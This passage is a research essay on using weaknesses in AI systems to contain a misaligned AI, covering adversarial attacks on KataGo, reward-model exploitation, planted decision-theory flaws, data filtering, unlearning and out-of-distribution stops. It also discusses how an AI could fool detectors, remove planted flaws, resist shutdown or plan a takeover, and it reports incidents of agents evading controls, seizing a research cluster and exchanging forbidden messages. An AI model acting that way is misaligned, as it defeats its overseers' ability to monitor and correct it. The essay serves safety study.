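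The first adversary won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It secured one corner and scattered stones elsewhere, which denied KataGo the territory around them under the scoring rules in use. KataGo passed anyway. The adversary then passed too, which ended the game with the adversary ahead. After its last move, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 percent, although it was about to lose by an average of 86 points.

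Wang and colleagues blocked this attack by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result. The adversary then lost every game. But when they repeated the training against the repaired program, they got a new adversary with a different and much more effective strategy.

### The cyclic trap

The new adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones and then captures the ring. In one game the researchers analyzed, the adversary opened so badly that KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90 percent before move 10. At move 20 the adversary began a small group in one quarter of the board that a strong player would consider lost. KataGo surrounded the group with stones that came to form a ring, and from move 74 the adversary gradually surrounded those stones. KataGo could have saved the ring at any time until move 189, with moves that someone who had played for a few months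 might find. It didn't, and it lost a game it had been winning by a huge margin.

KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99 percent for most of such a game and often collapsed only one move before the capture. Some of titotal's critics expected an AI to identify its weak skills and avoid plans that rely on them. KataGo could not have done so because the skill that failed was its judgment of the position.

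David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that the network learned to judge whether a group is safe using a local procedure that fails on large loops. For example, such a procedure might count a group's escape points by passing a running total from stone to stone. This could work well on a group that branches like a tree, but on a loop it might count the same points again. Loops are rare in normal games, so KataGo's training against itself did little to correct the error. Wang and colleagues found some support for this account inside the network. When they broke a loop by changing a single stone, a few signals in the 26th layer changed sharply, and later training on loops altered those signals in a similar way.

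More search helped KataGo, but not enough:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

At 10 million visits, a single move takes over an hour on a high-end home computer. The researchers also took ten positions in which KataGo, using 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win. With 500,000 visits, it found a winning move in eight of them. But in five positions from games KataGo had lost using 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move after 1 billion visits.

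Training the adversary took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, by exploiting a single flaw, but it never became a good Go player. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked as a beginner.

This flaw was in the activity KataGo had practiced most. The earlier examples involved new buildings or new kinds of task, where people would expect trouble. KataGo's case suggests that even an AI's strongest field can contain unfamiliar situations, and that people may need a purpose-built opponent to find them. Go players had used KataGo since 2019, but as far as the researchers knew, none had exploited the flaw.

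### Other programs and a human attacker

The adversary did much worse against programs it had not trained against. It won 6.1 percent of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. It was still predicting KataGo's replies, so its predictions were often wrong. These win rates are still notable because the best human players almost never beat these programs.

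A person could transfer the idea more successfully than the adversary could. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the adversary's games and then, without computer help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo-based program then available on a public server. The researcher won even after giving the program nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would normally make a human professional unbeatable. The researcher also beat Leela Zero after a few games of trial and error, and other people have used the trap against several more programs.

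Once someone had found the weakness, other people could use it without computing power, as long as the explanation was simple enough to learn. Many adversarial inputs for image classifiers are tiny changes to the picture that no person could notice or reproduce by hand, so a flaw of that kind would be harder to pass on.

### Attempts to close the gap

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08 percent of its practice games from positions in which the trap was already under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against the new network, even when the network was limited to 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against that network, using about half the original training compute. The retrained adversary used a variation of the trap to win 47 percent of games against the network at 4,096 visits.

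In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defense on later networks and tried two others. The two defenses that gave KataGo extra training largely stopped the attacks it had trained against, but newly trained attackers beat all three defenses.

| Defended program | Attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
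| KataGo, December 2023 | New loop | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | Last attacker from those rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | Newly trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Program with a different kind of network | Adapted loop | 65,536 | 78% |

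In the "gift" attack, which did not use a loop, KataGo gave up two stones in a position where it needed to take one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position blocked the recapture. This happened even though KataGo's network receives a signal marking the moves that the rule forbids. The new loop attack on the same network was less successful when KataGo searched more. *Beyond the Board*, an account of these experiments from the research organization FAR.AI, reports that the attack won 27 percent of games at 65,536 visits.

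Over the nine rounds, the researchers alternately trained KataGo to beat the latest adversary and trained an adversary to beat the updated KataGo. KataGo quickly learned to defeat each adversary in more than 95 percent of games, and training the adversaries took about 18 times as much computing power as training KataGo to defend against them. But an attacker needs only one strategy that works. The newly trained attacker had met none of the intermediate versions and used less than 5 percent of the computing power used to train the final one. Its failure at 4,096 visits shows that the defense made a reliable attack harder.

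The last defense tested whether the weakness came from convolutional networks, which build up their picture of the board from small patches. The programs that had lost to the loop all seem to have used them. Tseng and colleagues instead trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, rates it as just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits. The program had the same weakness, and even the original adversary, with no further training, won 2.5 percent of games against it at 512 visits. The researchers now suspect that the weakness comes from training a program against itself, since such a program rarely meets an opponent that tries anything it would not try.

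The newest network they attacked dates from May 2024, so these results don't show how a later KataGo would fare. An earlier comment under *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* said that KataGo might have one or two bugs that more training could remove, or that there might always be another exploit however many people fix. The later results fall between these two possibilities. Most of the reliable attacks were variations on the loop, which looks like one persistent flaw, but the gift attack was new. The commenter considered an endless supply of exploits very worrying, but it would be good news for people who hope to beat a misaligned AI.

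### Rehearsing against a copy

The attackers in Go had several advantages that people facing a misaligned AI might lack. KataGo stayed the same while they trained against it, and they could play as many games as they could pay for. Each game ended in a clear win or loss, and losing had no consequence beyond the computing time used.

Developers who hold an AI's weights, the internal numbers that training produced, could have most of these advantages too. They can freeze a copy and test it repeatedly. They can also use the weights to calculate how each small change to an input would affect the output, a method the Go researchers ruled out for themselves. If the AI copied itself to computers outside the developers' control, the developers would still have the same weights to practice on, at least at first.

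But the rehearsal has to resemble the real situation. Unlike a copy of a Go board, a copy of a company's or government's network is imperfect, and the AI may notice the difference. In the October 2026 incident involving Epoch AI's website, some agents recognized a copy of the site and found their way back to the original. Test results may also be unclear. If the AI does nothing harmful, the adversarial input may have disabled it, or the AI may have had no harmful plan or may have recognized the test.

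Outside the laboratory, people may get only one chance to exploit an AI's weakness. If an attack has a 6.1 percent chance of working against an AI it was not designed for, as the adversary's attack did against Leela Zero, a single attempt would fail about 94 percent of the time. Eleven independent attempts would give about an even chance of at least one success.

An AI can also change, either because it learns or because someone replaces it with a new version. Including a tiny share of special practice games in KataGo's training made its original adversary useless. The attackers needed about 1,155 days of computing on one graphics processor to recover, which would take less than 12 days on 100 processors. That would be fast enough if developers updated the AI every few months, but too slow if the AI corrected its own mistakes overnight.

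The underlying weakness outlasted any single attack on it and persisted through years of changes to KataGo and a switch to a different type of network. If developers trained a misaligned AI and its successor in similar ways, the successor might therefore share its flaws, though people would need new practice games to exploit them.

### Adversarial inputs as a weapon

FAR.AI, a nonprofit that employed several of the Go researchers, argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that this kind of weakness threatens many plans for aligning AI. A reader replied that people can also use adversarial inputs as a weapon against AIs. If researchers solved the problem, the reader argued, AIs could harden themselves against such inputs and people would lose the weapon.

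The reader's main example was a secret that testers can check. A misaligned AI that has broken into a server would have reason to hide the break-in, but it may also have to talk to people. Testers could search for a prompt that gets it to reveal the break-in, and they could check its answer by inspecting the server. This would give them something close to the clear score that the Go researchers had.

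Go provides only indirect evidence for this use. The adversary limited KataGo by making it lose, but KataGo had no hidden goal to reveal. An input that makes an AI fail at a task does not necessarily make it reveal anything, so testers would have to search for the two effects separately.

In the later discussion, a defender of the essay accepted that flaws in a powerful AI can be useful. For instance, developers might keep a flawed AI off the internet and use it to help build a sounder one. But if robustness is achievable in practice, a sufficiently advanced AI will probably achieve it on its own. There may be only a short period when an AI is deceptive enough to require such tests and still vulnerable enough for them to work. The reader who proposed the weapon did not expect it to provide strong protection either, and guessed that solving adversarial robustness would do more good than harm.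 A separate proposal is for developers to try to keep a few weaknesses in an AI on purpose.

### When the weak system is the one doing the checking

The essay's main concern is weak points in the AI systems that developers use to train and check a powerful main system, rather than the main system's own flaws. A reward model is a common example. People rate a sample of the main system's answers, the reward model learns to predict their ratings, and developers then train the main system to get high scores from the reward model. If the reward model gives high scores to some bad answers, training will push the main system towards them.

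FAR.AI judged how serious this is by asking whether the main system could exploit the helper and whether it would have an incentive to. The ratings below come from the essay and are openly subjective.

| What the helper does | Ability to exploit it | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores the main system's outputs during training | Medium | High | High |
| Supplies behavior for the main system to imitate | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
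| Works with copies of itself to answer harder questions, which the main system learns from | High | Low | Medium |
| Inspects or tests the main system without training it | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Nearly all the advantages that made the Go attack work are present in the highest-risk case. The reward model stays fixed between updates, the main system produces millions of outputs, each output gets a numerical score, and a failed attempt carries almost no penalty. People trying to exploit a misaligned AI in the world would have few of these advantages. If a beginner-level adversary can beat KataGo, a fairly unsophisticated AI may be able to beat the system that supervises it.

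This already happens on a small scale. Reward models have given high scores to gibberish, so developers penalize the language model being trained for moving too far from its original behavior. People can make similar mistakes. In one case, a robot trained on human judgments learned to appear to grasp an object without doing so.

A critic in the same discussion doubted that weak reward models are dangerous. If people keep rating new answers during training, they will see the gibberish and mark it down, and the reward model will learn from the correction. It only has to be right about the answers the main system currently gives. On this view, poor robustness means developers need more human ratings, and larger models have tended to need fewer.

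The reply was that developers may not be able to collect ratings fast enough, especially when training an AI to do things no person can do. Even a brief mistake could matter. If training rewards a harmful tendency for a while, a later penalty might remove it or teach the main system to hide it better. Evidence about which of these happens would do more to settle the dispute than further results from Go.

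FAR.AI proposes designing for failure. Developers would keep the main system from querying the tools that inspect it and use several checks that work in different ways, so that an exploit for one is less likely to work on the rest. After updating a reward model, they could also return the main system to an earlier version and retrain it. The reward model would still make mistakes, but the main system would not keep what it had learned from exploiting them.

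Other people and AIs can exploit the same flaws. For example, a hostile government or a misaligned AI might turn an aligned AI against its owners. According to the essay, most known adversarial inputs make a system look incompetent, which probably wouldn't cause a catastrophe directly. The danger it describes is a capable misaligned AI that a fooled helper fails to correct or a fooled defender fails to stop.

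### Whether stronger systems are harder to attack

All these uses of adversarial inputs depend on how fast robustness grows relative to general ability. The gap between the two widens and attackers gain if robustness grows more slowly, but it will eventually close if robustness grows faster. In 2023 FAR.AI knew of no quantitative law describing the trend.

In Go, greater skill gave protection against crude attacks. A version of KataGo from about a quarter of the way through its training, playing without search, lost every game to an opponent that placed stones at random and to another that played random moves near the edge. The fully trained version lost at most 45 percent of its games to any such simple strategy, but without search it lost every game to the trained adversary. People would therefore need more sophisticated attacks as systems improve, but such attacks could still exist.

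Image classifiers also became more robust to attack, but they still did much worse under attack than on unaltered pictures. According to *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, one of the best defenses in 2022 guaranteed correct answers on 77.8 percent of a standard set of pictures if an attacker could make only very small changes. The best ordinary classifier got 91 percent right on unaltered pictures. With somewhat larger changes, still invisible to people, the guarantee fell to 54.6 percent, which is below what a classifier from 2012 achieved without an attacker. In one 2020 experiment, deeper networks were more robust, even where their accuracy on unaltered pictures improved little.

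The essay cites a 2022 experiment in which attacks on language models worked even after considerable training against them. In 2024, Tseng and colleagues still listed language models among the systems that fail badly on adversarial inputs. Developers now have commercial reasons to remove these weaknesses. OpenAI, for instance, trains its models to resist prompt injections. That training is meant to protect users, but if it works, it may also remove some of the inputs that testers could use against a misaligned model.

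Size alone may explain little of any such improvement, because new models usually differ from old ones both in size and in how much their developers trained them to resist attacks. To separate the two, researchers would have to attack models of several sizes that received the same resistance training, and report how much computing power each attack took. If a successful attack always took 5 percent of the computing power used to train its target, an attack on a model that cost $1 billion to train would cost about $50 million, which a large developer or a hostile government could afford.

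### Before transformative AI, after it or never

An essay from FAR.AI considered three possible futures for adversarial robustness. In 2023, the authors' personal estimates were a 20 percent chance that researchers would solve the problem before transformative AI arrived, a 45 percent chance that they would solve it afterwards and a 35 percent chance that they would never solve it. Transformative AI means AI powerful enough to reshape the economy and society, and the essay counts the problem as solved if nobody can practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe.

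If the solution comes first, reward models and other helpers will become much more trustworthy while people can still check most of their work. But people will no longer be able to use adversarial inputs against the most dangerous systems when those arrive. FAR.AI considers this order the best case. A developer who relied mainly on exploiting a misaligned AI's mistakes might disagree, but would at least have better tools for preventing the misalignment.

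If the solution comes after the first transformative systems, those systems will be vulnerable, and so will the helpers that train them. People could exploit the systems' weaknesses during the most important period, but the AI in training could also exploit the helpers. The safety margin would then shrink as defenses improved. The essay compares this to the history of cryptography, in which attackers and defenders were evenly matched for decades. An encryption standard introduced in 1975 was broken in 1999, while its replacement, adopted in 2001, has held so far.

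By these estimates, there is an 80 percent chance that the first transformative AI will be exploitable and only a 35 percent chance that such systems will always be exploitable. The second figure may slightly understate people's chances of stopping a misaligned AI, because the essay counts a system as robust even if an attacker can temporarily divert most of its resources, as long as this causes no permanent harm and the attacker eventually runs out of such tricks. A temporary diversion at the right moment might spoil a misaligned AI's plan.

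If nobody ever solves the problem, everyone keeps the weapon permanently. FAR.AI suggests that the owners of AI systems might then refrain from attacking each other for fear of retaliation, as countries with nuclear weapons do. It considers this balance less stable than the nuclear one because many more groups could attack and it would be much harder to identify the attacker.

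## Weaknesses built in or preserved on purpose

KataGo's trouble with loops was an accident, and Go players used the program for years without noticing it. People who want to rely on an AI's weakness might do better to choose it themselves, because they would then know where it was and could keep it from interfering with useful work. Developers could plant an error in the AI's reasoning, withhold knowledge it would need to do harm, or make it stop or ask for help when a situation looks unfamiliar.

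### A planted error of reasoning

Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, argued that even a superintelligent AI could be very good at achieving its goals and still have a flaw that makes it choose badly in a few unusual situations. He calls such a flaw an Achilles heel, and the claim the Achilles Heel hypothesis. Developers must be able to introduce the flaw through design or training (implantability), and it must persist over time (stability). It must cause failures in niche situations (impairment) but do little or no harm in ordinary ones (subtlety). Researchers could refute the hypothesis by showing that people can rarely or never build highly capable systems with such flaws.

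Casper looked for candidates in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. Two of its main rules agree in most situations, but each fails in some cases. Causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects, while evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news to learn you had taken. Suppose a gene causes both a painful disorder and a love of bananas. Eating a banana doesn't cause the disorder, but an agent that follows the evidential rule would refuse one, because eating it would be evidence that the agent has the gene.

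Causal decision theory fails in a game that Casper takes from Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer. An agent can play as many rounds as it likes against a predictor that has its source code. Before each round, the predictor predicts which of two boxes the agent will pick. It makes that box cost the agent a dollar and puts 3 dollars in the other.

The agent reasons that the boxes are already filled and that its choice cannot change what is in them. If p is the probability it gives to the loss being in box A, then

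value of A = −1 × p + 3 × (1 − p) = 3 − 4p

value of B = 3 × p − 1 × (1 − p) = 4p − 1

These values always add up to 2 dollars, so whatever the agent believes about the boxes, at least one looks worth a dollar or more, and the agent plays. The predictor has foreseen the choice, so the agent loses a dollar. After 100 rounds it has lost 100 dollars and still expects to gain from the next one. An agent using evidential decision theory would refuse to play, because picking either box would be evidence that the loss was in it.

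The agent loses money on average whenever the predictor is right more than 75 percent of the time, because its average result per round is 3 − 4a dollars, where a is the predictor's accuracy. Developers who hold an AI's weights might reach an accuracy above 75 percent by running a copy of it. But an agent that chooses by a coin toss the predictor cannot foresee wins a dollar per round on average, so the trap works only on an AI that chooses predictably.

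Casper suggests that training pushes an agent towards evidential decision theory if it learns only from the results of its own choices, and towards causal decision theory if it also learns what the other choice would have yielded. In the box game, an agent trained the second way would see after every round that the other box had held 3 dollars. Casper's paper surveys paradoxes and does not test whether anyone can plant these errors in a trained system.

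People could use bad bets to make a misaligned AI give up money, computing power or time. In another of Casper's examples, an agent has a store of value that doubles at every step but costs a fixed amount to maintain. Waiting one more step always looks better than using the store, so an agent that assumes an endless future keeps paying and never uses it.

Casper raises two objections to using such bets for containment. First, the AI has to follow the rules of the game, and a powerful AI might just take the money. Developers could reward it for following the rules. He thinks this would be easier than aligning it fully, but still a significant problem. Second, the agent plays because it hopes for a reward, so people could get the same behavior more simply by bribing it. The box game is cheaper than a bribe, since the predictor always keeps the 3 dollars. But people still need to have 3 dollars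 that the AI wants, and a bribe also works on an AI without the flaw.

Another candidate, which does not depend on a bad bet, is the AI's belief that it is probably in a simulation and that the operators will shut it down for misbehaving. This belief gives the AI a reason to behave. Suppose behaving well is worth 90 to the AI in any case, and misbehaving is worth 100 in the real world and nothing in a simulation. The AI will then behave if it thinks there is at least a 10 percent chance that it is in a simulation. If misbehaving in the real world is worth 10,000, the AI has to be more than 99 percent sure that it is in one. The belief is therefore more useful if the AI has a goal it can nearly satisfy by behaving well. Casper also expects the belief to weaken over time if the AI never sees the operators intervene.

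### An AI that knows little about people

Withholding knowledge from an AI may be easier than planting an error in it. Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant proposed in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) that researchers put more effort into AI systems that do not model human preferences or thinking. A good model of human psychology makes it much easier for an AI to hide its intentions, get around security measures and manipulate people. An AI without one could still be extremely capable in a field such as engineering.

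Kumar and Garrabrant imagine an AI that designs a transit system for a new city. People test it on made-up cities and check that the designs look good. If the AI has learned what people approve of, it may produce designs that suit the testers rather than the passengers. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who studies past exams instead of the material.

Suppose that 10 percent of the AI's designs are good and that good designs always pass inspection. If the AI knows nothing about the inspectors, perhaps 5 percent of its bad designs also pass, so a design that passes has a 69 percent chance of being good. If the AI knows the inspectors well enough to get 80 percent of its bad designs through, that chance falls to 12 percent, even though the inspectors are just as careful.

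Even an AI with no knowledge of people could come to produce misleading designs. If developers reject the bad designs they notice and then adjust the system, they will gradually favor versions whose mistakes they don't notice. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure toward misleading designs is weaker than the pressure inside an AI that models its inspectors directly.

It is also unclear how people would use such an AI. Someone has to turn a vague wish into a precise task, and the usual methods for this rely on learning what people want. The tasks themselves can also reveal information about people. Transit systems are designed for people to use, and even abstract puzzles contain information about their designers. Kumar and Garrabrant suggested that an AI trained in computer-generated virtual worlds would be much less likely to develop a model of humans than one trained on human text and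 video. Developers have mostly done the opposite. Today's language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing, so human behavior is one of the domains where they are least likely to be weak.

### Filtering the training data

Developers can more easily withhold a narrower subject. Casper later co-led an experiment that withheld biology related to weapons, described in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The team searched the training documents for suspicious terms, then trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. Their stronger filter removed every document containing at least two such terms, about 8 percent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9 percent in the final phase. A weaker version used a small classifier to decide which flagged documents in the final phase were harmless. The filtering took less than 1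 percent of the computing power used for training.

O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models knew with a public set of four-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent on the original test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer separately. The filtered models scored about as well as random guessing on that version. They also did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, but kept some ability to pick the right answers. The researchers saw no loss of performance on unrelated subjects.

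The researchers compared filtering with circuit breaking, which adjusts a finished model to disrupt its internal processing of a forbidden subject. The table shows how well each safeguard resisted their attempts to undo it.

| What the researchers did | Filtering | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained the model on ordinary encyclopedia text | No change | Failed quickly |
| Retrained it on about 300 million tokens of related biology | Still resistant after 10,000 steps | Failed far sooner |
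| Put a passage containing the answer in the prompt | Failed | Held |
| Retrained it and also supplied the passage | Failed | Failed |

Earlier safeguards that developers add after training have usually failed within several hundred steps of retraining, where each step is one round of adjustments to the model. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is still not much. Their retraining took about 17 hours on two processors, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. O'Brien and colleagues think good training text would be harder to get. The question sets and documents they used had cost more than $200,000 to create, though that total also covered material on other subjects.

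Shah and colleagues count an ability as present if quick tuning brings it out. By that standard, a model with circuit breaking still has the ability, while a filtered model comes much closer to lacking it. But the filtered model still answered questions about a biology paper well when the researchers gave it the paper's summary. Combining filtering with circuit breaking prevented this until the researchers also retrained the model.

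They also tried teaching false biology, which is closer to planting an error. They had another model rewrite the documents to include mistakes, then mixed the results into the training data. This did not convincingly improve on filtering alone, and later retraining on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that even wrong text about biology helped the models guess answers.

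Filtering has worked less well on tendencies than on knowledge. Models trained without toxic text are sometimes easier to provoke into harmful behavior than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect this is because a model needs precise facts to answer a technical question but not to be abusive. Filtering can therefore widen the capability margin in a subject, but there is little reason to expect it to correct a wrong goal.

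### Single words, and removing knowledge afterwards

A document about something harmless can contain a few dangerous sentences, and a model can learn from them. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from French phrases scattered through English documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore filtered single tokens instead of whole documents. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, trying to remove knowledge of medicine while keeping knowledge of biology.

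The most effective version replaced medical tokens with a blank marker. The largest model trained this way predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents had a smaller effect, equivalent to dividing the computing power by about 30. Models trained on filtered tokens scored close to chance on two medical exams and slightly worse than the unfiltered model in biology, with no noticeable loss in other subjects. When asked to write answers to common health questions, they often repeated themselves or gave fluent nonsense, such as calling bone cysts a type of bacteria.

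Rathi and Radford also tested unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge a model already has. Their method, called RMU, pushes the model's internal signals on medical text towards random values while preserving its signals on other text. At first the unlearned model was worse at predicting medical text than the filtered models, but retraining restored its ability almost immediately. At the largest size, the model trained with tokens blanked out needed 13 times as much retraining text as the RMU model to match an unfiltered one. The model trained with whole documents blocked needed only 1.5 times as much as the RMU model. An AI that seems to know less in a test may therefore need much less retraining to regain the knowledge.

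Whichever method the researchers used, undoing it took less retraining relative to the original training in larger models. This held for filtering even though its advantage over RMU grew with model size. Rathi and Radford's largest model is tiny by current standards, so these results don't establish how much retraining a frontier model would need.

The approach suits medicine and dangerous biology better than some other subjects. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists as an open question whether filtering can limit abilities closely tied to useful ones, with offensive hacking and defensive security as its example. In most of the 2026 incidents, the worrying ability was breaking into computers. Removing everything relevant to that might also remove much of what makes a model good at programming. Another question in the paper is whether a model could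 assemble a dangerous ability from documents that each look harmless.

### Recognizing an unfamiliar situation

Rathi and Radford expected that a model without medical knowledge might be harder to control on medical questions. But after training to refuse such questions, the model with blanked-out tokens refused them twice as often as an unfiltered model, without refusing many more ordinary requests. They think it learned to distinguish material it had trained on from material it had not. If AIs can generally do this, developers could teach them to stop whenever they enter an unfamiliar domain, without deciding in advance which subjects to remove.

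The factory robot whose controller stops it at the open emergency exit works on a similar principle. Its sensors are monitored by an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input into fewer numbers and then rebuild the original from them. It rebuilds familiar inputs well and unfamiliar ones badly. The controller stops the robot when the reconstruction error, the difference between the input and the rebuilt version, passes a threshold.

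Suppose the robot has a light sensor on each side, and in the evenly lit factory both always show the same number. The autoencoder can compress the two readings into their average and rebuild them by repeating it. Readings of 5 and 5 come back as 5 and 5, with no error. When the robot opens an exit on its left, the sensors show 9 and 1. The average is still 5, so the rebuilt readings are again 5 and 5, and each is wrong by 4. If the threshold is 2, the robot stops.

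A new machine on the factory floor could still pass this check if it glows evenly and raises both readings to 6, because the autoencoder would rebuild them perfectly. In *Is there a ML agent that abandons it’s utility function out-of-distribution*, a critic of the proposal explained why collecting more training data might not solve this. Even if the data covered every compressed value well, a new situation could still compress to a familiar value while meaning something different to people. Adversarial inputs show that networks often group things differently than people do.

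The participant who proposed the autoencoder also suggested a second check. The robot would keep predicting what its sensors will show next, and a separate program would stop the robot if these predictions were wrong unusually often. This would catch a robot that no longer understands its surroundings. But it would miss the dust-collecting robot, which correctly predicts that soil will spill from a tipped flowerpot.

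The participant also wanted to add situations with large prediction errors to the robot's training so that it would handle them better. If this happened automatically, the safety margin would gradually shrink. A robot that froze at the exit could train on the view outside, go a little further before freezing again, and eventually leave the factory. The participant therefore thought people should have to authorize each update.

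### Asking a mentor

An AI could ask someone what to do instead of stopping. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, tested this with an agent that had learned to run to the end of each CoinRun level, whether or not the coin was there. The mentor was a second agent, trained on levels with the coin in random places, and it chose the first agent's next move whenever that agent asked for help. The researchers ran each method of deciding when to ask on 1,000 levels and compared how often the agent reached the coin for a given number of requests.

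They first had the agent ask for help when it was unsure which move to make. It collected more coins than it did alone, even when it asked rarely. But it usually asked at the far right wall, after it had passed the coin. It seldom asked when it came across the coin in an unfamiliar place, when it needed the help.

The researchers then used a program that detects unusual inputs. It worked better on the agent's internal signals than on the raw image, perhaps because the coin takes up little of the screen. But an agent that asked for help at random moments did about as well as one that used this detector, and much better than one that asked when it was unsure. Random requests probably helped because many came early, before the agent had passed the coin.

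To find out how well an agent could do, they trained two more programs on the test levels themselves to decide when to call the mentor. The one given the raw image called the mentor 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one given only the first agent's internal signals called the mentor 6.1 percent of the time when the coin was present and 13.4 percent when it was absent. This second program had learned to call the mentor near ledges, where coins often happened to be.

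Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's internal signals do not represent the coin at all. This may be slightly too strong, since Langosco and colleagues' agent hit misplaced coins a little more often than chance would explain. Either way, an agent that never learned to detect an object cannot detect that it has moved. Training did not require the agent to distinguish the coin from the wall, and this gap both produced its wrong goal and kept it from asking about that goal.

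Some of the same researchers have since developed a broader agenda on caution, which starts from the point that training data cannot settle every question. For example, a robot that learned to make coffee on an empty counter cannot tell from its training whether it may break a vase that is now in the way. In follow-up experiments with CoinRun and a maze game, the simple rule of asking for help when a level was taking a long time did better than sophisticated detectors. The researchers have also proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent can avoid catastrophic errors by asking a mentor for help, and that it asks less and less often as its performance approaches the mentor's.

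Researchers added an instruction to a language-model agent's prompt saying that it could quit, and should if it couldn't rule out harmful results. This improved its safety rating by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3 and lowered its helpfulness rating by only 0.03. That is a large gain for a sentence or two of text, but it relies on the agent to recognize the danger and follow the instruction.

### If the AI resists

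A planted reasoning error works only if the AI does not find and remove it. Casper notes that some of these flaws would disappear once the AI knew about them, and that it could learn about them from his paper. The AI could also build a successor without the flaw. Following a flawed decision theory can even lead an agent to replace it. For example, an agent using evidential decision theory would rewrite its own code if it got the chance before someone offered it a banana. Developers would therefore have to hide the flaw and also stop the AI from changing itself or building other systems, which already requires considerable control over it.

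Withheld knowledge doesn't depend on the AI's cooperation in the same way, because an AI cannot decide to remember something it never learned, but it could look the information up. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a filtered model with a search tool gives a malicious person little extra help, since the person could search directly. A misaligned AI acting on its own, however, could use the tool to find what it was never taught. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of safety research, also warns that a model can regain missing abilities through online tools. Filtering therefore protects people from a misaligned AI only as long as they also control what it can read. OpenAI's agents got around such controls in 2026, and the research cluster they took over could have given them the hardware for retraining, though they would still have needed suitable text.

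A detector that runs as a separate program can stop an AI that would not stop on its own. The designers have to keep the AI from tampering with the detector, and an AI that has learned how the detector works might choose actions that keep the sensor readings ordinary. Simple limits on time or the number of actions are harder to fool because they do not depend on recognizing anything.

Asking for help depends most directly on the AI's cooperation, since a misaligned AI that wanted to avoid interference could hide its uncertainty. The research agenda on caution acknowledges this. It proposes the method as part of training, with the aim of building an AI that is unsure what its true objective is and asks people because it wants to find out. Casper describes an earlier proof that such an agent will let people switch it off, but only under conditions that include a correct model of the reward.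 Without one, the agent may resist. An AI that has already settled on the wrong goal lacks this uncertainty, so it has no reason of its own to ask.

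## Why the gap in ability may not last

A misaligned AI that never asks for help may still fail because it lacks a skill its plan requires. People can rely on such a failure only if the AI cannot get around the weakness and the weakness lasts. Several of titotal's readers doubted that either condition would hold, and models released in 2026 provide evidence on both sides.

### Plans that avoid the weak skill

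titotal wrote that an AI trained only on computer work could not do a backflip on its first try in a robot body, no matter how many backflipping manuals it had read. A commenter agreed but expected the AI to know this too. It would choose a plan without backflips, or manipulate someone into training it to do them.

Robots already work around weak skills. In November 2026 the company Artificial Analysis published a test in which nine language models wrote code to control a simulated humanoid robot. Laurente-Ticong reports in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* that the models had persistent trouble with grasping. In every successful attempt to put a box on a shelf, the robot pressed the box between its palms without closing its fingers. A separate program kept the robot balanced, so the models didn't need that skill. Someone who had tested only the robot's grip would have wrongly concluded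 that it could not move boxes. Using the palms apparently didn't work for laundry, since no model got a single item into the washing machine.

titotal replied that a takeover would include steps like the laundry, for which the AI has no substitute. The most plausible plan he could think of was for an AI to gain wealth and power through a company or small country that believed it was in control. Even then the AI would have to keep a conspiracy secret without having trained for it, so it would have to gamble at some point.

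The disagreement is partly about whether different harmful plans would fail at the same step. Suppose an AI has 20 possible plans, and each has a 90 percent chance of requiring a skill the AI lacks. If these chances are independent, the chance that its weaknesses block all 20 plans is only 12 percent. If every plan depends on the same skill, such as keeping a conspiracy secret, that chance is 90 percent.

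Secrecy may well be a step that different plans share, but a quick plan needs less of it than a slow one. Copies of one AI may also conspire more easily with each other than with people. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had exchanged forbidden messages for weeks, although a team at OpenAI had noticed some of the messages.

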